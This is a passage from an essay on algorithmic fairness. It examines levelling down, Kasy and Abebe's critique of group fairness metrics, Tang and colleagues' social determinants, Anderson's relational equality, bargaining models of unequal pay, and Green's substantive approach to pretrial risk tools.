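Maximin is close to John Rawls's view that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the people who have least. Strict equality would take 10 from one group and 30 from the other, and nobody would gain. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many consider it a serious objection to egalitarianism. An egalitarian can answer that equality is not the only thing that matters and that a benefit to everybody may outweigh it. A lender that treats a fairness metric as a fixed rule cannot weigh equality against such a benefit.

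The hypothetical bank would face this problem if it had to satisfy demographic parity. To match Group 1's approval rate, it would have to make at least 300 bad loans in Group 2, and that group's average utility would fall from 0.76 to at most 0.50. The bank could instead cut Group 1's approval rate to 32%. Even if it then approved only people who would repay, Group 1's average utility would fall from 3.40 to 3.02 and Group 2 would gain nothing.

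*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) gives the example of a new drug that makes the last year of life easier for some cancer patients but causes severe side effects in others. On a scale of healthy years lost, a patient scores 0 if the drug works without side effects, −0.4 without treatment, and −0.8 with side effects. Treatment is therefore expected to help only patients who are more likely than not to avoid side effects. Fewer patients from a minority group meet this condition, because the clinical trials did not include a representative sample.

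A hospital that followed demographic parity might then treat minority patients who would do better without the drug. Someone with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects could expect −0.56 with treatment and −0.4 without it. The hospital might also refuse the drug to majority patients who would benefit. Maximin would rule out both changes if they left the worst-off group with less.

The example also shows how much the framework takes for granted. Maximin protects minority patients from a treatment that is bad for them, but the drug they have still suits them less well than it suits other people. Hoffmann would ask why the trials left them out, and choosing among patterns of distribution does not explain that.

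The framework partly addresses her complaint that fairness research considers too few kinds of harm. Hertweck and colleagues define utility as what people have reason to want, and they say it could include freedom and autonomy. The weights can also differ between groups. If refused applicants in Group 2 had no other bank to turn to, the weight for a wrongful refusal might be −1 in Group 1 and −4 in Group 2, which would reflect Hoffmann's point that the same mistake can harm some people more than others. The researchers also compare only groups whose membership plausibly affects people's results. In a society that is both racist and sexist, these include combinations of race and gender, so a group need not be defined by a single trait.

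However, Hertweck and colleagues count only the utility people gain or lose through the decisions, and ignore how well off they were before. The "worst-off" group is therefore the one that benefits least from the algorithm, even if it is better off overall. Suppose a tutoring service's algorithm benefits rich pupils by 2 points on average and poor pupils by 3. Maximin would favour a new version that gave rich pupils 2.5 and poor pupils 2.6, although it would shift help from the poor to the rich. The service could give more weight to the benefits of poor pupils, but only if somebody looked at their lives outside the tutoring.

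### Does an algorithm increase inequality?

Economists more often judge a policy by its effect on a whole population. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, apply this approach to algorithms. A decision-maker chooses whether to treat each person, for instance by hiring them (W = 1) or not (W = 0). Treatment costs c and brings a return M, such as the value of a worker's output. The decision-maker tries to maximise

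μ = E[W × (M − c)]

which for an employer is profit. It therefore hires everyone whose predicted return is greater than the cost. Kasy and Abebe call M "merit", in quotation marks, because it measures only what the decision-maker cares about. They use a separate variable, Y, for what matters to the person, such as income or time spent in jail.

They make three criticisms of the leading fairness metrics:

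- The metrics treat inequality as legitimate if differences in merit explain it, wherever those differences came from.
- They cover only how one algorithm treats people, so they ignore inequality in the wider population, including inequality that unequal treatment might reduce.
- They compare groups and say nothing about inequality within them.

An example adapted from one of theirs illustrates the first criticism. An employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In Group A, 80 would be productive, and in Group B, 60 would be. A productive worker produces 1 unit of output, an unproductive one produces nothing, and each costs half a unit to employ. At first the employer knows only each applicant's group. It hires everyone, because the average applicant in either group would produce more than they cost. It then buys software that identifies productive workers perfectly.

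| | Before the software | After the software |
|---|---|---|
| Hired from Group A | 100 | 80 |
| Hired from Group B | 100 | 60 |
| Share of hired workers who are productive | 80% in A, 60% in B | 100% in both |
| Employer's profit | 40 | 70 |
| Applicants without a job | 0 | 60 |

By the standard of predictive parity, the employer was unfair before it bought the software and fair afterwards. Yet 60 people have lost the chance of a job, 40 of them from Group B, and nobody has asked why fewer people in that group were productive. Kasy and Abebe prove that predictive parity always holds when the return is yes-or-no and a decision-maker predicts it perfectly and maximises profit without constraint.

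The criticism does not apply to every metric. Kasy and Abebe acknowledge that measures of disparate impact do not depend on merit. In the example, demographic parity held before the employer bought the software and failed afterwards, when Group B's hiring rate was 75% of Group A's. Equalized odds held both times, so an auditor who relied on it would have noticed no change.

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) makes the charge more strongly, writing that this kind of fairness encodes "the interests of capital owners". That seems to conflict with Hardt and colleagues' estimate that equalized odds would cost a lender about a fifth of its potential profit. Kasy replies that the conflict between fairness and profit disappears as prediction approaches perfection. He is right, but real lenders cannot predict nearly that well, so the metrics still restrain them in ways they would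 not choose. His argument works better as a warning that improvements in prediction could make a system look fairer while it sorts people more harshly.

The second criticism concerns what Kasy and Abebe call narrow bracketing. Suppose Groups A and B each have 200 members, half of whom are productive. Each member of Group A already has one unit of income, each member of Group B has none, and a job adds one unit. A government subsidy leads an employer to hire everyone in Group B and the productive half of Group A, so 300 people have an income of 1 and 100 have an income of 2. If the government ends the subsidy, the employer hires only productive workers. Predictive parity now holds, but 100 members of Group B have no income. The change would count as progress under a test of the employer's decisions. The example does not show that ending the subsidy was wrong, because it ignores whoever paid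 for it.

A fairness rule can also increase inequality within a group. Suppose an employer pays 0.7 per worker and has four applicants from each group. Their returns would be 1, 1, 2 and 2 in Group A, and 0, 1, 2 and 3 in Group B. The employer hires everyone except the applicant with a return of 0, so its workers have an average return of 1.5 in Group A and 2 in Group B. If the law requires predictive parity, the employer can comply by turning away the two applicants from Group A with a return of 1. This is another case of levelling down, because those two lose their jobs and nobody else gains one.

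### Testing effects and power

Kasy and Abebe recommend asking how an algorithm changes the distribution of income, jail time or whatever else matters to people. An auditor first chooses the outcome, a measure of inequality and the population to study. The auditor then estimates how much treating each kind of person would change inequality, and compares the algorithm with an alternative:

change in inequality ≈ α × average of [Δw(x) × e(x)]

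Here Δw(x) is the change in the probability that a person with features x receives the treatment, e(x) is the effect on inequality of treating such a person, and α is the share of the population that the algorithm covers. If an algorithm covers very few people, even a large change in how it treats them will barely alter inequality in the country.

They tried the idea on the COMPAS data, using ProPublica's cut-off of 4. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives. In one, they lowered every black defendant's score by a point and raised every white defendant's by a point. In the other, the scores predicted reoffending perfectly. The last column shows the difference in days between the 25th and 75th percentiles of jail time.

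| Scores | High scorers who reoffended (black, white) | Average days in jail (black, white) | Spread of jail time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67%, 55% | 49, 37 | 24 days |
| Actual | 64%, 60% | 53, 29 | 25 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 66, 43 | 60 days |

Predictive parity improves at each step down the table, while inequality in jail time grows. The racial gap almost doubles between the first row and the second, from 12 days to about 23, and then stays about the same, so the figures do not quite support Kasy and Abebe's claim that inequality between the races also grows from one scenario to the next. Perfect prediction mainly increases inequality among defendants in general. Some people would accept that, because the extra jail time would fall on people who went on to reoffend.

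These estimates assume that defendants with the same recorded features received different scores for reasons unrelated to how long they would otherwise have spent in jail. That is a strong assumption, since a lawyer's skill or a defendant's manner in court might affect both the score and the time in jail. Kasy notes in his later paper that the method also has trouble with rigid rules. If a lender never approves anyone below a cut-off, its records contain no evidence of how a loan would have affected those people.

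Kasy and Abebe also want to know who chooses the objective. They connect this with ownership, since whoever controls the data and the algorithm usually decides what it should maximise. To measure power, they work backwards from decisions to the "welfare weights" that would justify them. A weight is the value that a decision-maker would have to place on an extra dollar for a particular person. If the decision-maker treats that person, the weight must satisfy

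weight > cost of treatment / benefit to the person

and if not, the weight must be smaller than this ratio. For instance, a city might run a training course that costs $1,000 a place and would raise a graduate's income by $2,000 or a long-term unemployed person's by $5,000. If it admits only graduates, the implied weight is above 0.5 for graduates and below 0.2 for unemployed people. The city is acting as if a dollar for a graduate were worth at least two and a half times as much as a dollar for someone out of work.

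This comes closest of all the formal proposals to Hoffmann's interest in how institutions produce advantage. An auditor can use it to see who benefits from a rule as well as who loses, without finding anyone at fault. But the weights describe the results of power more than power itself. A company that maximised profit and cared about nobody's income would still produce a pattern of weights. The weights would not show who had approved the policy, or whether the people it affected had any way to change it. The examples also use familiar goods such as income and liberty as outcomes, so Kasy and Abebe do little to address the harms that Hoffmann thinks lists of such goods leave out.

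### Measuring places as well as people

Metrics that compare races or sexes can also hide differences in where people live. Tang and colleagues want fairness researchers to measure social determinants, which are conditions that shape the lives of everyone in a particular setting. Under their definition, a variable is a social determinant if it meets three tests:

- It describes a setting that people share, such as a neighbourhood, school or legal jurisdiction, and not an individual.
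- It describes a condition that policy, investment or other social forces largely shape. Pollution can qualify, since governments and companies influence where it occurs.
- If it summarises the people in an area, somebody drew the area's boundaries without using the characteristic that the variable describes.

Tang and colleagues apply these tests to a history of redlining, the practice of marking mainly Black districts as bad places to lend.

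| Variable | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant's race | Protected attribute | Describes an individual |
| A zip code | Neither | Only an administrative label |
| Racial makeup of a redlined district | Proxy for a protected attribute | Officials drew the boundary according to race |
| Racial makeup of a zip code area | Social determinant | Postal boundaries do not depend on race |
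| School funding per pupil in a zip code area | Social determinant | A condition that policy can change |

The distinction between a zip code and school funding is useful because nobody can improve a zip code, but a state can improve the schools inside it. The third test, strangely, excludes the makeup of redlined districts, one of the clearest products of structural injustice in the table, because officials drew those boundaries unjustly. The rule is meant to stop researchers from reintroducing race under another name, but it could also keep them from studying boundaries drawn to separate people.

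### College places and neighbourhoods

Tang and colleagues show why location matters by analysing a college that reserves seats for a racial minority. Applicants come from a rich region and a poor one. Within each region, race makes no difference to preparation, but more applicants from the rich region reach any given score. Minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor region. They prove that the quota can require non-minority applicants from the poor region to score higher for admission than minority applicants from the rich region.

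Suppose 200 minority applicants and 800 others compete for 100 college places, and the college reserves 40 for the minority. It then admits 20% of minority applicants and 7.5% of the others, and the proof applies these rates in both the rich and the poor region. If people in the rich region are twice as likely as people in the poor region to reach any high score, then the score that 20% reach in the rich region is reached by 10% in the poor region. Non-minority applicants from the poor region must be in the top 7.5% there, so they need a higher score than minority applicants from the rich region. But if people in the rich region are four times as likely to reach a high score, only 5% of people in the poor region can match the rich region's top 20%, so non-minority applicants from the poor region need a lower score than minority applicants from the rich region.

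The quota's side effect is therefore worse when the regions are more equal, which Tang and colleagues call a paradox. In general, the side effect is certain unless there is some score at which the rich region's success rate is at least η/η′ times the poor region's. Here η is the minority's share of places divided by its share of applicants, and η′ is the same ratio for everyone else. In the example, η is 2 and η′ is 0.75, so η/η′ is about 2.7.

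The paradox depends on an assumption in the proof that the quota does not require. Tang and colleagues assume that the college admits the same share of each group from both regions, which means it sets a lower bar in the poor region. If the college instead ranked all the applicants within each racial group, every non-minority applicant would face a higher bar than every minority applicant, however unequal the regions were. The side effect would then be certain and the paradox would disappear. The broader point still holds, because a quota based only on race can overlook people who went to the same poor schools. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, the model leaves out discrimination within regions and schools, which could justify considering race as well as place.

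The US Supreme Court rejected strict racial quotas in 1978 and effectively banned race-conscious admissions in 2023. Tang and colleagues also model "top-percentage" plans, under which a public university guarantees places to the best students at every high school, as in Texas. In their model, these plans move places from the rich region to the poor one for applicants of any race.

### Evidence from incomes and cancer screening

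Tang and colleagues studied incomes in California by combining 2023 census data with an index that ranks areas by deprivation. The median annual income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. Even an intersectional metric would hide this difference if it treated these women as one group. But the areas may not have caused the difference, because people with more money can move to better areas, and an index of socio-economic disadvantage will give worse ratings to places where people earn less.

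Another test on census data is more relevant to fairness metrics. The researchers trained models to predict income and then adjusted them to satisfy demographic parity by race. In one model that used the deprivation index as an input, the largest gap in positive prediction rates between African American, white and Asian people fell from 12 percentage points to 1.4. But within areas of low, medium and high deprivation, the gaps were 5.1, 7.7 and 4.8 points. African American people had the lowest rate in the least deprived areas and the highest in the middle group, so the differences partly cancelled out in the overall figures. This is the same problem as fairness gerrymandering, except that the hidden groups differ by place.

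The last study concerns breast cancer screening at OSF HealthCare, a US health system with hospitals in cities and rural areas. It used about 54,000 screening records from about 45,000 patients between 2012 and 2022. The average age at first screening differed by more than three years between white women in richer areas and white women in poorer areas, and the median age differed by nearly five, even though the health system had a single guideline for everyone. A comparison by race and sex could not have found this difference, because all the women were white. Tang and colleagues suggest transport and access to care as possible reasons.

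They then simulated what would happen if women in poorer areas had their first screening at the same ages as women in richer ones. With 10,000 screenings, early detections rose from 1,367 to 1,461, an increase of about 7%. The simulation counted a detection as early if a woman had her first screening no later than the age at which her cancer began. Earlier screening was therefore bound to help, and the useful result is the size of the increase. The researchers say the simulation does not prove that structural barriers caused the delay. It also does not show which reform would get women to a clinic sooner.

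### Is place just another category?

The first of two objections Tang and colleagues answer is that researchers could treat a neighbourhood's deprivation like race or sex and apply the existing methods to it. They reply that those methods usually aim to make a model perform equally well in different places, whereas their own aim is to find out what makes the places different. A lender's model might predict repayment equally well in two neighbourhoods, one of which has worse schools, without giving anyone a reason to improve those schools.

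The second objection is that causal models of discrimination already include social conditions, because they trace the effects of race through education and housing. Tang and colleagues reply that imagining a change in someone's race is different from imagining a change in school funding, and a government can change only the funding. Pollution and poor schools also harm people of every race who live nearby.

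Their replies are persuasive about diagnosing a problem, but their suggested metric, "Social Determinant Parity", is more conventional. It compares predictions or outcomes across areas with different levels of deprivation, so it measures gaps much as demographic parity does. A lender that had to close such a gap could level down by approving fewer people in richer areas.

Place can also give people a new way to discriminate. Tang and colleagues warn that a company might use neighbourhood deprivation as a legally acceptable substitute for race. Officials might also redraw boundaries to change the results. The researchers recommend using social determinants to audit systems, and using them to decide individual cases only if someone documents a clear justification.

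Tang and colleagues' approach answers Hoffmann's complaint about the search for culprits well, since it can detect disadvantage that continues after the prejudice behind it has gone. It also shows differences among people who share a race and sex. Tang and colleagues cite Hoffmann only in passing, in a list of work on combining protected attributes, although she argued that combining attributes was not enough. An audit of this kind may also find a cause that the audited company cannot remove. For example, a lender might learn that its refusals are linked to school funding, which it does not control.

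### Values inside the formulas

Some of Hoffmann's examples don't fit any of these models. At the airport scanner, an officer decides a stranger's sex in public. Baumann and colleagues could give that experience a weight of −3, but a shorter queue worth +3 would then cancel it, as if the airport had done nothing wrong. The models also largely leave out relationships between people, such as an employer and an applicant, and take institutional standards as given, such as the Ontario college's rule that only students who finish on time have succeeded.

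Somebody must also choose the weights, outcomes and areas. Hertweck and colleagues suggest that representatives of the people affected should help choose the weights, with advice from experts. They also ask how much of its own benefit the decision-maker should give up for fairness, but they offer no principle for deciding this. When they tried their method on German credit data, most of the best available compromises between fairness and profit would have lost the bank money. They assume the bank would reject these, so the people affected could negotiate only over the remaining options.

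In *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, Cooper (2020) warns that computer scientists state their mathematical assumptions carefully but often leave their moral ones unstated. One paper that Cooper discusses proves that a lender or employer could make more accurate decisions about a disadvantaged group by collecting more information about its members. The proof may be correct, but it treats collecting data as harmless. US officials have long watched some disadvantaged groups more closely than others, so collecting more data about them would add to this surveillance in order to reduce inaccurate decisions. Tang and colleagues' proposal carries a similar risk because detailed data about a small neighbourhood can identify the people who live there, so they recommend restricting access to exact addresses.

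Hertweck and colleagues point out that someone who picks a standard metric without considering whose benefit counts still makes that choice implicitly. Cooper recommends stating moral assumptions openly and then varying them to see whether the conclusion changes, as researchers already do with mathematical assumptions.

The hypothetical bank shows why this is worth doing. With a weight of −5 for a default, approving half of Group 2 was certain to reduce the group's average utility. If a default is only as bad as a wrongful refusal, with a weight of −1, Group 2 starts with an average of 1.40, and approving half of its members could raise this to 1.70. Demographic parity would then help the group it had seemed to harm, if the bank chose its borrowers well. The break-even weight is about −3.1, and the bank's records don't show whether a default is better or worse than that for the borrower.

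## What changes if fairness is about people's standing rather than their shares?

The wider models count more of a decision's effects on people, but they still measure how much each person or group ends up with. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1999) argues that egalitarians should care first about how people stand in relation to one another. Her theory is a version of relational equality, the view that justice requires people to live as equals, without domination or inferior status.

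In a reply to critics later that year, Anderson (1999) illustrated the difference with *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. The Supreme Court cited research suggesting that segregation made black pupils feel inferior and so learn less. Anderson thinks segregation would have been wrong even if the schools had had equal resources and the pupils had been resilient enough to be unharmed, because it branded them as inferiors. An auditor who found equal budgets and equal exam results could still miss that wrong.

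### The case against compensating for bad luck

Anderson's main target is luck egalitarianism. Arneson (1999), one of the critics she was answering, describes its aim as removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer "through no fault or choice of their own". It allows inequalities that result from people's choices. Luck egalitarians call being born blind bad brute luck and losing a bet bad option luck.

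Anderson objects that the theory leaves people whose choices turn out badly without a claim to help. On its strictest version, an uninsured driver who causes a crash has no claim of justice to further medical care. If the crash blinds him, a post office could turn away his guide dog while admitting the dogs of people who were born blind. People who give up wages to look after children or sick relatives, most of them women, count as having chosen their poverty, so they have no claim either.

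She thinks the theory treats the people it does help little better than those it doesn't. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends out cheques with letters of explanation. In the letters, the board tells disabled people that their lives are less worth living than other people's, and tells the ugly that money may console them for having no friends. She thinks keeping the letters secret would not help, because the payments would still be based on pity.

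The state would also have to pry into people's past choices. To decide whether a man with lung cancer deserved treatment, officials might ask how hard he had tried to resist cigarettes as a young soldier in combat. Claimants would have strong reason to present themselves as helpless.

This last objection applies to some uses of software. Suppose a benefits agency trained a model to predict whether claimants had lost their jobs through their own fault, and paid only those it judged blameless. Even if the model had the same error rates for every race and sex, Anderson would object to the agency asking whether claimants were at fault, and making the model more accurate would not satisfy her.

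Anderson's critics replied that luck egalitarians compensate people for being less fortunate, not for being inferior. She accepted that compensation is not insulting in itself, but said it becomes so when the state pays people because others find them repulsive, or makes them prove that they lack talent and are not just idle. Some of the critics were also willing to help people who were partly to blame. She called that an advance, but pointed out that they had not said how badly off such people might become before getting help.

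### What institutions owe people

Anderson's own theory, democratic equality, has a negative aim, to end oppression, and a positive one, to create a community of equals. Two people are equals, on her account, when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles that the other could accept. She wants institutions to guarantee certain capabilities, a term from the economist Amartya Sen for what a person is really able to do or be. Anderson groups them by role:

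- As human beings, people need food, shelter, medical care, and the freedom to move about and think for themselves.
- As workers, they need education, a free choice of occupation and fair value for their labour.
- As citizens, they need votes and free speech, but also the use of streets, shops, buses and telephones, and the ability to "appear in public without shame".

The guarantee lasts for life, so nobody can lose it by taking risks. Everyone must have the same number of votes, but the guarantee usually covers only as much of a capability as a person needs to stand as an equal. To be an equal citizen in the United States, for example, a person needs to be able to read English but doesn't need a doctorate in literature. Some people need more resources than others, such as a wheelchair or an adapted van, to reach the same level.

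The airport scanner that made an officer choose each passenger's sex is easier to criticise on this theory than on any distributive one. A transgender passenger may be as rich as anyone in the queue but still unable to pass through a public place without shame. On Anderson's view, compensation would not be enough, because a remedy should match the injustice and private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression.

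### A hiring game

In *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, Fish and Stark (2022) brought Anderson's theory into computing with a small game about a job. They describe one situation they think most people would call unfair, then show that the usual definitions of fairness permit it. They do not define relational equality mathematically.

A firm has a vacancy and a candidate needs work. The firm offers a wage w, between 0 and 3. If the candidate accepts, the candidate's payoff is w − 1 and the firm's is 2 − w. The candidate breaks even at a wage of 1, and a wage of 1.5 splits the gains equally. If the candidate refuses, each side takes whatever the wider market offers. Both sides know the rules and the payoffs, but they can only guess what the market would offer.

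The table gives three possible outcomes for equally productive candidates, in a market that would in fact pay 1.5.

| | Low expectations | High expectations | Low offer, accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage both sides think the candidate could get elsewhere | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Firm's offer | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Candidate's response | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses and earns 1.5 elsewhere |
| Candidate's payoff | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
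| Firm's payoff | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The candidate with low expectations takes a bad job because nothing better seems to be available. The candidate then never finds out what other firms would offer, so neither side discovers its mistake. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts them. If every firm shares the belief, it comes true, because no firm will offer this candidate more.

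Fish and Stark call an outcome "blatantly unfair" to someone whose payoff is zero or less if both sides would gain in another equilibrium. The low-expectations outcome meets this definition. They argue that a firm cannot justify such an offer in terms the candidate could accept, because both could have done better. This test doesn't require candidates to prove that they deserve more, or an auditor to know anyone's race.

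Now suppose the firm offers 0.5 to every candidate, and all of them have low expectations. Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration all hold. Similar individuals receive similar treatment, and no candidate would have got a different offer if they had been of another race. Economists would find neither of their usual kinds of discrimination, since the firm dislikes nobody and no group is less productive on average.

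The first and third columns also contain the same offer, with very different results for the candidate. Fish and Stark conclude that nobody can judge this kind of unfairness from a firm's decision rule alone. An auditor would have to know what the candidates believed and what other options they had.

That conclusion is more persuasive than the definition of blatant unfairness, which still depends on payoffs. Fish and Stark acknowledge that a rule that maximizes the smaller payoff would also prevent the outcome they object to. They expect the two approaches to differ in more realistic settings, where people disagree about what is valuable, but they leave that for later work. The definition also does not cover inferior treatment above the break-even wage. If a firm pays one worker 1.1 and an equally productive worker 1.9, both come out ahead, so neither outcome is blatantly unfair. An ordinary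 comparison of pay could detect this if the low wages went mostly to one group.

Fish and Stark do find one case where the ordinary metrics, which compare groups, make sense. If a single employer controls all the work and has fewer jobs than candidates, it can hire one person only by turning away another, and no choice counts as blatantly unfair. Fish and Stark add that such a monopoly may be a better reason to change the market than to adopt a metric.

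### Equal workers, unequal pay

In the hiring game, mistaken beliefs keep wages down. In *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, Kamp and Fish (2024) ask whether unequal pay could persist even when threats to walk away are credible and workers differ only in how they bargain.

Their model works as follows:

1. Firms and candidates meet at random, and each pair bargains over a gain of 1.
2. A coin toss decides who makes the first proposal.
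3. If the other side rejects it, either of them may leave and look for a new partner.
4. If both stay, they swap roles, but the delay has reduced the value of any deal.

Each participant also has a threat to fall back on if the other side departs from the expected deal. The threats are credible, meaning that carrying them out would be in the participant's own interest.

Kamp and Fish prove that very unequal deals can be stable. With two types of candidate, the largest possible gap between them is

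(δ − τ) / (1 − τp)

where δ is the share of a deal's value that survives one round of delay, τ represents the waiting and searching involved in finding a new partner, and p is the chance that a firm meets the better-paid type. If δ is 0.9, τ is 0.4 and the types are equally common, the gap is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. One type can then get about 71% of the gain from being hired and the other about 8%. Nobody can do better by bargaining differently, because everyone expects everyone else to keep to the same pattern. Equal pay can be stable too, and the model does not predict which pattern a market will settle into.

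With the same numbers, firms can also keep about 92% of the gain from every candidate. Any metric that compared candidates would then show perfect equality. This supports Kasy and Abebe's complaint that such comparisons leave out the decision-maker's power.

Kamp and Fish suggest that social norms may produce such patterns in real life, for example if people expect women not to negotiate. Software could also produce them. If enough landlords trust an algorithm's estimate of the market rent and charge that amount, the estimate becomes the market rent.

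They then had a standard learning algorithm play each side of a simpler, two-round bargaining game. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts its offers after seeing how each alternative would have done. In one example, a firm starts by offering half of the gain to two candidates, with offers in steps of 5%. A candidate who is at first willing to accept 5% can end up with only that, while one who at first insists on 95% can end up getting it. The result depends on starting points and on how the algorithm breaks ties, so it shows what could happen and doesn't establish what commercial hiring software does.

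A fairness metric could detect the gap between 71% and 8% if the two types of candidate matched two social groups. Kamp and Fish accept this, but warn that equalising pay "may not last", since the workers began as equals and the gap appeared anyway. Their warning is a reasonable suspicion rather than a result, because they do not model a law that requires equal pay. Firms might comply with such a law while it is enforced.

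Both models explain precisely how low status can lead to low pay without any difference in ability, but they cover status itself in much less detail. Neither model's labour market includes unpaid family carers, whom Anderson accuses luck egalitarians of abandoning.

### Formal and substantive fairness

Green also draws on Anderson, but he explicitly rejects turning her ideas into another formula. He proposes a different way of working instead.

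He starts from a distinction in law and philosophy. Formal equality means treating like cases alike at the moment of decision, as in a contest where the same rules apply to everyone. Substantive equality aims to end social hierarchies, so it requires looking at what happens before and after the contest. A college that admits students strictly by their grades satisfies formal equality, even if black applicants went to much worse schools.

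Colleges in this position seem to face a choice between ignoring that some applicants attended worse schools and giving those applicants special treatment, which others resent. Green draws on Anderson and two legal scholars, Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin, to find an alternative. Governments could improve the schools, so that grades differed less by race. They could also create more routes to a comfortable life without a degree, so that a rejection mattered less. Either reform would make the dispute over admissions less bitter, though neither would settle whom colleges should admit.

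Green thinks research on fair algorithms has been formal in this sense, and that its narrow focus makes the conflict between metrics look unavoidable. Researchers who study only the decision have to treat the unequal base rates that cause the conflict as fixed. They also treat what happens to people with bad scores as fixed, which makes the choice between metrics seem so serious.

Researchers who treat fairness as a matter of shares tend either to choose calibration or to try to balance the metrics against one another. Those who choose calibration say that a score should reflect only a person's risk. Those who try to balance the metrics argue that algorithms at least make the trade-offs explicit.

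Green tests both responses by imagining a perfect predictor. If a court could predict perfectly and detained everyone who would reoffend, then at the reoffending rates in the Broward County data it would jail 510 of every 1,000 black defendants and 390 of every 1,000 white ones. The court would have no trade-off between metrics to balance. Green accepts that such a tool would help low-risk black defendants whom a judge might otherwise stereotype, but he thinks it would punish black communities for living in conditions that make crime more likely.

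His argument does not depend on faulty arrest records. He believes the difference in risk is partly real and that past and present discrimination caused it.

### The pretrial case

In Green's three-step method, reformers first ask whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, the ordinary metrics are appropriate. If either answer is yes, they look for changes outside the decision, and only then consider whether an algorithm could help.

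For detention before trial, Green answers yes to both questions. He then proposes two kinds of reform.

| | Reducing disparities before the decision | Reducing harm after it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Weaken the link between race and risk | Weaken the link between risk and punishment |
| Reforms | Better access to education, welfare and housing; decriminalising conduct that states made criminal in order to control minorities | Detaining fewer people; giving high-risk defendants practical support; limiting the damage that detention does to jobs and to the chance of acquittal |
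| Possible uses of algorithms | Extending access to welfare and housing; speeding up the removal of old criminal records | Directing support to people who need it; testing whether risk tools do what their makers promise |

Reforms of the first kind could make the metrics conflict less. Suppose that, in each group, a risk tool's high-risk ratings are correct 60% of the time and the tool misses 30% of the people who reoffend. With Broward's base rates, it would wrongly rate as high-risk about 49% of the black defendants who would not reoffend and 30% of the white ones. If better schools and housing cut the black reoffending rate from 51% to 45%, the false positive rate for black defendants would fall to about 38%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 19 points to 8, with no change in how often the tool's high-risk ratings were correct.

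Reforms of the second kind change the consequences of the tool's errors without changing the errors themselves. Suppose the court stopped detaining people charged with minor or non-violent offences, and so jailed only a fifth of those with high-risk ratings in each group. It would wrongly jail about 10% of the black defendants who would not reoffend and 6% of the white ones. Far fewer people would be wrongly jailed, but black defendants who would not reoffend would still be about 1.6 times as likely to be jailed as their white counterparts.

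To address the obvious worry about crime, Green reports that several places have stopped seeking detention for such charges without a rise in reoffending. He also cites research in which detention prevented some crime in the short term but made defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect on crime. If those findings hold elsewhere, fairness and safety conflict less than is usually assumed. Courts that deal mainly with violent charges could follow his advice in fewer cases.

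### Is standing too vague to guide design?

Demographic parity is easy to compute, but nobody has a formula for standing as an equal. Green admits that his questions have no neutral answers. People who defend risk tools tend to answer no to both parts of his first step, which leads them back to the ordinary metrics. He wants disadvantaged communities to have a strong voice in answering these questions because he thinks they are usually better at recognising hierarchies. This addresses who should decide, but communities can disagree among themselves.

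Anderson comes closer to a test when she says that equality works mainly by limiting the reasons on which a state may act. She imagines a flu that gives black children a cold but could kill white children. Separating schools by race until the epidemic ended would be acceptable, she argues, because officials would be acting to save lives and not out of contempt. Designers could similarly ask whether they would be willing to explain a system's purpose to the people it sorts, and the model that looked for blameless claimants would probably fail that test.

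But if we judged systems by the reasons behind them, we would excuse many harmful ones. Nothing suggests that the people who built the health algorithm that predicted patients' costs felt contempt for Black patients. If contempt were the only wrong, Anderson's theory would have the weakness that Alan Freeman found in US courts, which excused discrimination that nobody intended. To condemn the algorithm, Anderson would have to use the other part of her theory and argue that sick people lacked effective access to medical care, which is a claim about whether they had enough of something.

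### Do shares still matter?

Shares still matter to Anderson. She would guarantee everyone enough, raise pay for low-wage workers, and reduce great wealth wherever it can buy political influence. But she denies that a gap is unjust in itself. She sees no compelling reason to worry about the distance between the prosperous middle class and Bill Gates, so long as the very rich do not buy elections or oppress people.

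An auditor who accepted Anderson's theory would therefore still measure shares, but would look for different things. Suppose landlords in one city use software that accepts 90% of applicants from each of two groups, and everyone refused becomes homeless. In another city the software accepts 60% of one group and 50% of the other, but the council finds a decent home for everyone refused. The first city satisfies demographic parity, but Anderson would object to it more, because she considers homelessness "a condition of profound unfreedom". In the second city she would still want to know why landlords refused one group more often, since the reason might be contempt.

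Scarcity is a harder problem for her view. Arneson objected that some people's disabilities are so severe that bringing them up to the guaranteed level would be extremely expensive. She replied that the guarantee is an ideal, and that society must be able to justify any compromise even to those left worst off. An agency with a fixed budget would still have to rank people's claims, and it would probably need a distributive principle to do so.

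Her discussion of organ transplants shows what an acceptable ranking might look like. She supports giving a liver to whichever patient would gain more years of life from it, even if that patient is an alcoholic and the other is blameless. Neither patient has to prove that they led the better life. She therefore accepts some ways of scoring people. A hospital could use a model to predict which patient would gain more years, and it would then have good reason to check whether the model's errors fell more heavily on one race.

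### Does Green resolve the conflict or avoid it?

Green accepts that the impossibility theorem still holds for decisions about individuals in an unequal society, although he writes of an "escape" from the impossibility of fairness. Better schools and housing might take a generation to equalise base rates. Until then, judges with risk scores still have to decide each defendant's case, and Green does not say which metric should govern those decisions.

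The conflict can also reappear within his own reforms. Suppose Broward County had used COMPAS scores to offer people housing and treatment instead of jailing them. A high score would then have been a benefit, and the people who needed help but did not get it would have had the complaint. Among defendants who were later arrested again, COMPAS gave low scores to a larger share of white defendants than Black defendants, so a larger share of the white defendants would have missed out on help. Equalising those shares could still have broken calibration.

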